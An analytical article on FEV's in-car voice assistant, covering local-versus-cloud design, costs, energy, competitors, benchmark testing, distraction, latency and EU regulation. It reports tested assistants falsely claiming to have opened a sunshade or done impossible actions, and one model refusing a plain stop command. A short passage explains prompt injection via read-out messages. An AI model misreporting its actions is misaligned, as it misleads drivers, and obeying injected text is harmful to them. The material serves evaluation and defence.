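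The researchers also made the initial list of functions more than six times shorter by giving the model only names and brief descriptions. The software loads a function's full definition after the model selects it. Without the notes, this method lowered the mixed-task score from 0.88 to 0.73, but with them it raised the score to 0.94. A car with a hundred functions could use the same approach to avoid the long prompts that slow down a local model.

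Notes of this kind would also be sensible to send to the cloud. They are short, and because they are ordinary text, software in the car could remove names and addresses first. But a note might leave out a detail that matters for a later request.

### When the cloud does not answer

If the connection drops completely, the car can detect this and use the local model at once. A weak connection is harder to handle, because the request may have reached the data centre and the answer may still arrive or may never come.

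NVIDIA recommends that the assistant keep track of every task it has sent out, when each should finish and whether the car is online, and that it have a fallback ready. Suppose a driver asks for a charging stop with a good café, and the car then enters a tunnel. The assistant should say that it is still waiting, because otherwise the driver will probably repeat the request and create a second task. If the deadline passes, the assistant can offer charging stations from the stored map and look for the café later.

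The deadline is a compromise. If the car waits two seconds before switching to the local model, every request that the cloud fails to answer takes more than two seconds. For commands that both models can handle, the car could start both at once and use the local answer if the cloud's doesn't arrive in time. This has little downside because the local model would otherwise be idle, but the software must ensure that only one answer reaches the vehicle.

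Late answers can be dangerous. Suppose the driver of a parked car asks the assistant to open the tailgate, nothing happens, and the driver sets off. If the function call arrives from the cloud a minute later, the car must not carry it out. Each request therefore needs an expiry time. The car should also run the permission check just before carrying out a call, using its current speed, regardless of which model wrote the call.

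### Which requests belong where

A model running in the car has the advantage that its response time hardly varies, though the cloud may sometimes be faster. On Thor, a model of Phi-4-mini's size would need about 0.6 seconds to read a 1,000-token prompt and write 50 tokens. A data centre can do the same work faster, but the mobile network adds perhaps a tenth of a second with a good signal and several seconds with a bad one.

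Privacy is a stronger reason to run models in the car, as long as the data stays there. A local model offers little protection if the speech recognizer runs in the cloud, because the recording still leaves the car. Images of people are especially sensitive. In its latest cockpit, Bosch runs face recognition in the car and uses the cloud for complex tasks that take a long time or involve several devices, according to Gasgoo's *Bosch Next-Gen AI Smart Cockpit Secures Project Award* (2026).

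Cloud models are far more capable than Phi-4-mini. They have much broader knowledge, and a model stored in a car doesn't contain current information, such as whether a restaurant is open today. Open-ended questions, trip planning and anything that needs current information should go to the cloud when there is a connection.

Updates are also easier in the cloud, where an engineer can correct a fault for every car at once. Sending a new 2.5 GB model to 100,000 cars means transferring 250 terabytes, and some cars will be offline for weeks. A carmaker that keeps its LoRA weights in a separate file could send only that file, which is much smaller. A local model does have the advantage that it changes only when the carmaker decides to change it.

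### The cloud bill

A rough calculation can test FEV's claim of lower backend costs. The assumptions are that a driver gives 20 commands every day of the year, each command uses 1,000 input tokens (mostly function definitions) and 50 output tokens, and the carmaker pays list prices.

20 × 365 × 1,000 = 7.3 million input tokens a year

20 × 365 × 50 = 0.365 million output tokens a year

OpenAI's price list gives the prices of a small model, GPT-6 Luna, and a medium one, GPT-6 Sol. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives the price of a leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's Azure cloud service charges the same for Astra as OpenAI does.

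| Cloud model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per car per year | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.91 | $9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $18.25 | $183 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $73.00 | $730 |

For 100,000 cars, the yearly bill would be about $91,000 with Luna and $7.3 million with Astra. FEV's claim therefore depends on which cloud model the local one replaces. Few carmakers would use Astra for commands as simple as hiding a music panel. If the alternative is a model like Luna, moving all these commands into the car saves less than a dollar per car per year.

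Cloud prices are also falling quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that on 30 July OpenAI lowered the price of Luna's predecessor by roughly 80 per cent, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. The same commands would have cost around $9.50 a year at the old price and $1.90 after the cut. GPT-6 Luna more than halved that again. FEV announced its project three weeks before the cut, so its case for lower costs had weakened by the end of the month.

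OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for text that GPT-6 Luna has recently processed. If 900 of the 1,000 tokens never change and qualify for this discount, Luna's yearly cost falls to about $0.32, excluding a small storage charge. A European carmaker that wants its data processed in a particular region would pay 10 per cent more.

Reasoning can raise the cost further. Many large models write hidden notes before they answer, and the customer pays for these as output. The lowest reasoning setting in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is "low", so the model may write more than 50 tokens even for a simple command. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 200 tokens of reasoning each time, the yearly cost would rise from $73 to $131.

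Speech recognition costs more than the small language model. If each command lasts four seconds, a driver speaks to the car for about 487 minutes a year. OpenAI charges $0.0045 a minute for ordinary transcription, or $2.19 a year per driver, and $0.017 a minute for live transcription, or $8.27 a year. A carmaker that uses a cheap cloud model could therefore save more by moving the speech recognizer into the car than by moving the language model.

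A small local model can mostly take over only requests that were already cheap, and it can't remove the cost of web searches. At OpenAI's price of $10 per thousand, one search costs as much as 80 commands to Luna. One search a day adds $3.65 a year per driver, four times the annual cost of the driver's 20 daily commands.

### The cost of hardware in the car

The ten-year costs in the table are also the most a carmaker could spend per car on local hardware and still save money. Compared with Luna, the limit is $9, which is too little for a separate automotive computer with its processor, memory, casing, cooling and wiring. Compared with Astra, the limit is $730, which might be enough, although prices are unlikely to stay the same for ten years. Neither Bosch nor NVIDIA has published a price for its add-on computer.

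The cost of memory alone could cancel out the saving. At 4 bits, Phi-4-mini and 4,096 tokens of context take up about 3.3 GB. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as data centres bought more of the supply, and carmakers don't publish what they pay. At an assumed $10 per gigabyte, the memory would cost $33, as much as 36 years of Luna. To break even with Luna over ten years, memory would have to cost less than $2.80 per gigabyte, even if everything else were free.

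Running the assistant in the car can cost less if the car already has a suitable computer. A carmaker that fits DRIVE AGX Thor for automated driving has already paid for the processor and its memory. If 3.3 GB of that memory is unused, the assistant needs no extra hardware, so even a small saving on cloud fees is worth having.

However, a carmaker may have reserved the spare capacity for future versions of the driving software, which usually grow. If the assistant uses it, the carmaker may later have to remove the assistant or limit the driving updates. The cheaper cars that would benefit most from a small model are also the least likely to have a powerful driving computer.

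Engineering adds to the cost in either case. Replacing Luna in 100,000 cars saves about $913,000 over ten years, but the carmaker has to use that money to pay for fine-tuning, testing and every later update for every language and model range. A carmaker with ten million cars on the road could spread those costs over 100 times as many cars.

Carmakers still have a financial reason to use local models that doesn't depend on the average price. A carmaker usually receives most of its money when it sells the car, but the cloud bill continues for as long as people drive it, and could grow if drivers use the assistant far more than expected. The cost of hardware is known on the day of sale, and some carmakers may pay extra for that certainty.

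### Energy

The energy for one local command is its response time multiplied by the computer's power. Assume that the computer draws an extra 60 watts while it answers. At 0.6 seconds per command, that makes:

60 W × 0.6 s = 36 joules

A computer installed only to run the assistant also uses energy when idle. If it draws 10 watts in that state and the driver spends one hour a day in the car, it uses 36,000 joules a day while idle, or 1,800 for each of the 20 commands. FEV has published no such figures, so the real ones could be quite different.

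For comparison, Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. That figure includes the energy for idle machines and cooling in the data centre, but not for the mobile network. It is probably too high for a car command, because a chatbot's answer is usually much longer than a function call.

| Where the model runs | Answering | Waiting | Total per command |
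|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fitted only for the assistant | 36 J | 1,800 J | 1,836 J |
| Spare capacity on a computer already running | 36 J | 0 J | 36 J |
| Cloud, by Google's 2025 figure | – | – | 864 J |

Energy use, like cost, depends on whether the car needs another computer. If the command runs on a computer that is already on, it uses a small fraction of the energy of a cloud prompt. A separate computer uses about twice as much energy as the cloud, and would have to idle below 4.6 watts to match it. Data centres have an advantage over a separate computer because thousands of users share each machine, so it spends less time idle.

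These amounts are all small. Ten watts for an hour a day uses 3.65 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to drive an electric car about 20 kilometres. At an assumed 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1.10, slightly more than a year of Luna. The driver pays for this electricity, while the carmaker usually pays for the cloud, so a local model can lower the carmaker's costs while raising the total.

A carmaker could reduce the waste by letting the computer sleep until the driver says the wake word. The computer would have to either keep its memory powered while it sleeps or load several gigabytes into memory when it wakes, and the first command might take noticeably longer.

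### What other firms chose

Most of FEV's competitors also combine the car and the cloud, but they disagree about the hardware. In January 2026, Bosch presented an add-on computer, the AI extension platform, which uses NVIDIA's Orin chip and adds 150 to 200 trillion operations per second. It needs only power and an Ethernet cable, so a carmaker can add it to an existing design without changing the rest of the electronics. Bosch offers it with active air or liquid cooling, which suggests it produces a lot of heat under heavy load.

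This is the most expensive way to replace a cheap cloud model, but Bosch wants the computer to do much more, including interpreting camera images and planning several steps at once. It also connects the car to Microsoft 365. In one example, a driver joins a Teams call by voice and the system switches on adaptive cruise control. The announcement doesn't include a price or identify a car that will use the computer.

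Bosch has a firm order for another design. Gasgoo's *Bosch Secures New Program from Leading Chinese Automaker* (2026) describes an AI cockpit that uses a Qualcomm Snapdragon chip, with mass production due in the third quarter of 2027. That chip also runs the cockpit, so the car doesn't need a separate computer for the assistant. The carmaker's name is not public.

Cerence, a company that specializes in voice assistants for cars, takes an approach closer to FEV's. It builds its CaLLM models by fine-tuning openly available models on its own automotive data, and runs them both in the car and in the cloud. NVIDIA's *Driving Impact* reports that Cerence optimized its assistant, xUI, for DRIVE AGX Orin first. According to Microsoft's *CES 2026*, xUI works with or without a connection and lets each passenger speak to the car separately. Microsoft and NVIDIA both helped with xUI, so FEV's two technology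 suppliers also support one of its most direct competitors.

Visteon (2026), an American maker of cockpit electronics, announced software in March that continuously assigns tasks to the car or the cloud based on speed, privacy and the state of the connection. Visteon keeps functions that can't tolerate a delay in the car and uses larger cloud models for jobs such as predicting when a part will need maintenance. FEV's description doesn't include such a router, but Visteon has not published measurements of how well its software assigns tasks.

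BMW relies more on the cloud. Its new assistant uses the technology of Alexa+, Amazon's assistant, whose large models run in data centres. BMW planned to introduce it during 2026, starting with the electric iX3. A cloud assistant is easier to introduce quickly because it needs no powerful new computer in the car, but drivers lose its more advanced abilities without a signal.

Many companies could sell a carmaker something similar to FEV's system, judging by NVIDIA's list of partners for its AI Box. Bosch, Visteon, Desay SV, Lenovo, PATEO and ThunderSoft supply the computer with its basic software, while Cerence, Amazon Alexa, ArcherMind and Volcano Engine supply models and assistants. FEV is not on the list. The partners do not necessarily have products in cars on sale. Of the systems described here, only BMW's had a named model and a launch planned for 2026.

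FEV's clearest opportunity may be with carmakers that already put a capable computer in their cars and want a small model adapted to their own functions. These carmakers would avoid the cost of an AI Box and could keep their chosen cloud assistant.

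## Testing the system before it reaches drivers

A product has to work every time, not only in a demonstration. It also has to tell the driver when it can't do something, avoid distracting the driver, resist attacks and pass legal approval. FEV has published no results on any of these. In the closest public test of in-car assistants, the winning system, which relied on a large cloud model, completed 70 per cent of its tasks in all three attempts. Models as small as Phi-4-mini have no published score on that test.

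### Why one success is not enough

*CAR-bench*, which researchers at BMW and the University of Augsburg built, simulates a conversation between a driver and an in-car assistant. A second language model plays the driver. Of the assistant's 58 functions, 27 change something, such as a window or the route, and 29 look up information. The assistant must also follow 19 rules, and ordinary code checks 12 of these while a language model judges the other seven.

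The January 2026 paper describes 240 tasks, but the *CAR-bench* project page now lists 254. In 100 ordinary tasks, the assistant can do what the driver wants. In 98 others, the researchers removed something it needs, so it should say it can't help. The remaining 56 are ambiguous, and the assistant has to find out what the driver means before it acts.

A request to open the sunroof appears in all three forms. The rules require the sunshade to be fully open, and the assistant must check the weather first and ask for confirmation if it is raining. In the ordinary version, the driver asks for the sunroof to be half open. One assistant opened the sunroof and sunshade correctly but failed because it skipped the weather check.

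In the second version, the function that opens the sunshade is missing. The assistant opened the roof anyway and told the driver that the shade was open too. In the ambiguous version, the driver doesn't say how far to open the roof, but the car has a stored preference of 50 per cent. The assistant checked the weather and asked for confirmation, then opened the roof all the way because it had not looked up the preference.

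The assistant also fails if it makes a wrong change and then corrects it, because a window that moves unexpectedly can distract the driver.

The main score counts a task only if the assistant completes it in all three attempts. If it has a 90 per cent chance each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of three successes is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 73 per cent

A single attempt can't distinguish a function that always works from one that happened to work that time.

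A model tends to fail on the same tasks, so its repeated attempts are not independent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 84 per cent of single attempts at ordinary tasks. It completed 80 per cent of the tasks three times in a row, compared with the 59 per cent expected if every task had been equally hard. It never solved 7 per cent of the tasks and solved the other 13 per cent only some of the time. Engineers will easily find the tasks that always fail, but those that fail occasionally are more troublesome because they can pass a demonstration and then reach customers.

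### The latest scores

The table shows the percentage of public tasks that each model completed in all three attempts. The average weights the three kinds of task equally. The scores for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from the project page.

| Model | Ordinary | Something missing | Ambiguous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 76 | 64 | 48 | 63 |
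| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 74 | 39 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 48 | 46 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 60 | 36 | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 27 | 22 | 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 37 | 12 | 28 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 26 | 11 | 12 | 16 |

The smallest models in the table have 32 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as Phi-4-mini. One of them, xLAM-2-32B, specializes in function calls and still came last. It did much better on the ordinary tasks, which resemble its training data, than on the other two kinds. FEV should therefore not assume that training on well-formed commands will also teach Phi-4-mini when not to act.

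However, training on the right examples might help a great deal. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model in *Talk to Me, Jarvis* was more accurate on racecar commands than every cloud model tested, though that task was far narrower. *CAR-bench* also predicts that specialized training could close the gap, but its own tasks are too few to train on.

Memory would also be a problem for a small model on this benchmark. The function definitions take up about 10,000 tokens and the rules another 3,000. Phi-4-mini would need about 1.6 GiB to store the keys and values for those 13,000 tokens, more than half the size of its 4-bit weights. A dashboard configurator with a dozen functions would need far less memory.

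The models' mistakes are often hard for a driver to notice. When something needed for a task was missing, GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done things it could not do. GPT-5 more often did not mention that it had been unable to carry out a secondary step, such as a weather check. On ordinary tasks, about 80 per cent of GPT-5's persistent failures came from acting before it had the necessary information.

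### What happened on hidden tasks

The 2026 competition described earlier used 30 hidden tasks because developers can tune a system to public ones. IJCAI (2026), an international AI conference, lists the final evaluation for 19 July.

Wu and colleagues, most of them at the electronics and car company Xiaomi, won the open track. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged. After each round of practice, a language model compares successful and failed attempts and writes short instructions for operations such as controlling the lights. At each step of a conversation, the assistant selects the relevant instructions.

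In one practice task, the windows were fogging up, the fan was off and the function that controls it was missing. Without the instructions, GPT-5.5 switched on the defroster and air conditioning and told the driver this would clear the fog faster. With them, it explained that it couldn't start the defroster properly because it couldn't control the fan.

On the hidden tasks, the method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50 to 70 per cent, or from 15 tasks to 21. The median time per task rose from 21.2 to 25.9 seconds, and the average cost per attempt from $0.17 to $0.27. A task can involve several exchanges with the driver, but these times are still long for a car.

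Hidden tasks matter because public scores can greatly overstate performance. With GPT-5.5, Wu and colleagues' method scored 94.5 per cent on the public tasks, which they had also used to develop the instructions. With the same model, Matveev's system, which writes the rules into code, scored 87.3 per cent on a public test set but 60 per cent on the hidden one. The hidden tasks were also harder, so tuning to the public tasks may explain only part of that drop.

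Thirty tasks are too few to approve a product. Even if a system passed all 90 attempts, its true error rate could easily be 3 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 commands, a tester needs about 3,000 varied commands in a row without an error.

The simulated driver also makes mistakes. When *CAR-bench* ran each task five times with GPT-5, these mistakes alone prevented a perfect result on 6 of the 100 ordinary tasks. The tests use only text, so the score leaves out noise, accents and passengers talking at the same time.

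### Judging answers in words

Software can easily compare a function call with the correct one. A spoken answer, such as an explanation of a warning light, is harder to check because many wordings can be right, so testers often use another language model to evaluate it.

*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) used this method to compare programs that search for errors in an assistant. Each program had two hours. One of the assistants they tested was an industrial system from BMW that drew on car manuals. The organizers first tried several judges on 1,000 questions and answers that people had checked. They chose GPT-4o mini for its balance of accuracy, speed and cost. It scored 0.824 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (2025), the most balanced judge, GPT-4, scored between 90 and 92 per cent.

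A judge that is wrong about one answer in ten can help engineers find faults, but it can't show whether an assistant is right 95 or 99 per cent of the time. If FEV extends its system from dashboard commands to questions about the car, people will have to check at least a sample of the answers.

### Whether talking to an assistant distracts the driver

Talking to a voice assistant can take drivers' minds off driving, even though voice control should let them keep their eyes on the road. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 people in a moving driving simulator. Each person drove three times for about 15 minutes: once without an assistant, once with an assistant that played prepared messages, and once with a ChatGPT-based assistant that could hold a conversation. Each drive included four stressful events, such as a child running into the road or another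 car cutting in.

The participants drove most steadily with the ChatGPT assistant:

| Measure of variation | No assistant | Prepared messages | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up and braking | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Position in the lane | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

All three differences between ChatGPT and the other conditions were statistically significant. Of the 39 people whose first choice the researchers could count, 25 preferred the ChatGPT assistant, even though it mishandled about 35 per cent of requests, partly because of poor connections and speech recognition errors.

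This is encouraging, but a driver absorbed in a conversation might keep neatly to the lane and still brake too late for a child. Bond and colleagues did not report reaction times or where the drivers looked. The participants were 24 years old on average, never had to turn at a junction, and could choose when to talk. None had used ChatGPT by voice while driving before, so some of the effect may have come from novelty. A human operator triggered the assistant's comments on the stressful events.

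The study is also a poor guide to FEV's configurator because the assistant it tested had no screen. A driver who moves a dashboard panel by voice will probably look to see whether it worked. Bond and colleagues cite a field study of 100 cars in which glances of 1.7 seconds or longer significantly increased the risk of a crash. At 100 km/h, a car travels 47 metres in 1.7 seconds. A useful test would compare how long drivers look away from the road when they change the dashboard by voice, by touchscreen and with physical buttons.

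People also asked for things that FEV's demonstration doesn't cover. Of the 251 remarks and requests that the researchers sorted by topic, only four were about controlling the car and six were for music. The largest group was 98 general questions, including one about linear programming. A carmaker that offers open-ended conversation should expect drivers to use it for much more than vehicle functions.

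Bond and colleagues describe earlier research in which drivers made fewer errors when talking to a passenger than when using a hands-free phone, because passengers paused or changed the subject when the traffic became difficult. An in-car assistant could similarly delay its replies while the driver is braking hard or merging.

### How delays affect spoken commands

Drivers can accept a two-second delay when changing the dashboard layout, but not when stopping the car. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested an open-source system that turns speech into driving actions. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four cloud models, with ten commands each for motorways, junctions and parking. The models' choices were not sent beyond the test computer.

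| Model | Average total delay | Longest delay | Distance at 100 km/h during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 128 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 126 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 145 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | over 17 s | 105.1 s | 2.9 km |

Gemini was slow because it reasoned before answering. The longest delay matters more than the average because a driver can't predict which command will be slow.

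A local model would remove only part of the delay. Speech recognition alone averaged 1.2 to 1.6 seconds. If a model like Qwen3-4B then needed 0.36 seconds on NVIDIA's Thor computer, the total would still be 1.6 to 2 seconds.

Some errors were more serious than the delays. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" with an apology that it could not assist, while the other three models selected a stop. In another test, the recognizer returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a change to the left lane. Software outside the model could have prevented the second error by rejecting the empty transcript.

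These results show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in a car. The researchers tested only 30 commands and had to repeat them aloud for each model, so the speech recognizer made different mistakes each time. The models' choices matched those of a simple keyword program for 57 to 70 per cent of commands, but that program also made mistakes, such as choosing a lane change for "Please speed up". None of the models was small or trained for cars.

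### Driver monitoring

FEV has not published a comparison of generative AI with the specialized driver-monitoring systems already in cars. These systems typically use an infrared camera and software that tracks the driver's eyelids, head position and gaze direction many times a second.

A multimodal model might recognize situations that such software has no category for, like a driver reaching for a dropped bottle, and it could explain what it saw. It might still be no better at noticing that someone is falling asleep, so FEV would have to run both systems on the same recordings and count how many dangerous moments each one missed.

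False alarms matter as much. Suppose a system checks an alert driver once a minute for an hour a day and is wrong 1 per cent of the time. It will give about four false warnings a week, enough for many drivers to start ignoring it. The recordings should include people with sunglasses, face coverings and different skin tones, in both daylight and darkness.

The dashboard demonstration provides almost no evidence about any of this because the driver starts every interaction. A monitoring system has to watch continuously and determine when to speak without being prompted.

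### Automated driving

General multimodal models have begun to drive real cars, though only in very simple conditions. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four of them control a Toyota Corolla at low speed on a course of cones in a car park. The models received camera images and set the steering and speed. The car could keep moving while a model was processing, so a slow response affected the driving.

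Each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. Two of the four models improved considerably from one attempt to the next. Whether a model agreed to drive depended partly on how the researchers described the task.

Remarkably, a model without special training for driving can complete such a course. But the test didn't compare it with a specialized driving system, so it can't support FEV's claim that multimodal models improve recognition. FEV may also be considering a different use, in which a multimodal model helps a conventional driving system interpret an unusual scene, such as a police officer directing traffic, but doesn't steer the car.

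To test that idea, FEV would need to run a driving system with and without the extra model on the same rare situations, then check that the model doesn't worsen the system's performance in ordinary ones, for example by falsely detecting a pedestrian. Success with dashboard commands is little evidence that the model would pass either test, because a voice assistant handles only a few requests an hour, while a driving system has to interpret its surroundings many times a second.

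### Which rules apply to which function

Before selling a new type of car in the EU, a carmaker needs type approval, an official confirmation that the design meets the legal requirements. The requirements depend on what the AI does.

| Function | Specific legal requirements | Main safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the dashboard by voice | The speedometer and required warning lights must stay visible | Hidden warnings and long glances at the screen |
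| Driver monitoring | EU rules on drowsiness and distraction warnings | Missed danger and false alarms |
| Automated driving | Separate approval of the driving system | Collisions |

UN Regulations 155 and 156 apply to all three. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers such as FEV. Regulation 156 covers software updates.

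A language model creates a security risk called prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it should only read. If the assistant reads out a message that says "open all the windows", it must not treat the sentence as the driver's command. Testers should plant such instructions in messages, song titles and web pages. The permission check described earlier limits the damage if the model follows one.

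The EU's General Safety Regulation requires cars to warn distracted drivers, starting in July 2024 for new types of car and July 2026 for all new cars. The detailed rules require a warning when the driver looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for more than 6 seconds at lower speeds. Both limits are much longer than the 1.7-second glances in the field study, so a dashboard that never triggers the warning could still be distracting.

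The EU AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to AI safety components in cars. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A dashboard assistant will usually not be a safety component, but its provider must still make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

Carmakers commonly expect their suppliers to follow international standards, even though these are not laws. One of these, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. Showing the wrong music panel would receive the lowest rating, while headlights that go out at night would need much stricter safeguards.

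A language model can also cause harm without any fault, by misunderstanding a command. ISO 21448 covers dangers of this kind, including answers that arrive too late. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Among other things, it calls for a system's behaviour to match "the expected human intent", and it suggests methods such as testing with deliberately difficult inputs. Feakins and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to this problem.

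They also describe a difficulty that applies to FEV. Safety engineers normally want to trace how a supplier developed a component, from the training data to the final test, but a carmaker that adapts a general model didn't control its original training. Phi-4-mini's open weights don't solve this, because they don't show everything Microsoft trained the model on.

### Updating the model after sale

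Before releasing a retrained model, a carmaker must check under UN Regulation 156 whether the update affects anything covered by the car's approval. If it does, the carmaker also needs the approval authority's agreement before release. Adding a massage function probably won't require that agreement, but a new dashboard layout that moves the speedometer might.

The carmaker also has to record which software each car has and protect the update against tampering. The car must install the update only when it is safe to do so, and owners must be told what will change. If the installation fails, the car has to restore the previous version or remain in a safe state. For a language model, restoring the previous version may require keeping both the old and new versions of a file of about 2.5 GB.

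The regulation doesn't specify how many voice commands the carmaker should retest. A carmaker should compare the old and new models command by command, because the overall score can stay the same while individual functions break. When Matveev replaced gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.5 and changed nothing else, the system scored 60 per cent on the hidden tasks with both models. With GPT-5.5, it solved 23 tasks at least once instead of 20, but repeated its successes less reliably.

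### What a buyer should ask FEV to measure

A carmaker considering FEV's system could ask for these results, all from the exact model and computer that it would install:

- The share of commands that succeed in every one of several attempts, using recordings of drivers that FEV did not use for training.
- How often the system acts, or claims to have acted, when the car lacks the function or the request is unclear.
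- The typical and longest times from the end of a spoken command to the change on the screen, with other software running and with the internet disconnected.
- How long drivers look away from the road and how quickly they react to a hazard, compared with using a touchscreen and buttons.
- The number of forbidden actions that get past the permission check, including in tests with prompt injection.
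- The commands that worked before an update and failed after it.
- For driver monitoring and automated driving, missed dangers and false alarms per hour, compared with a specialized system on the same recordings.
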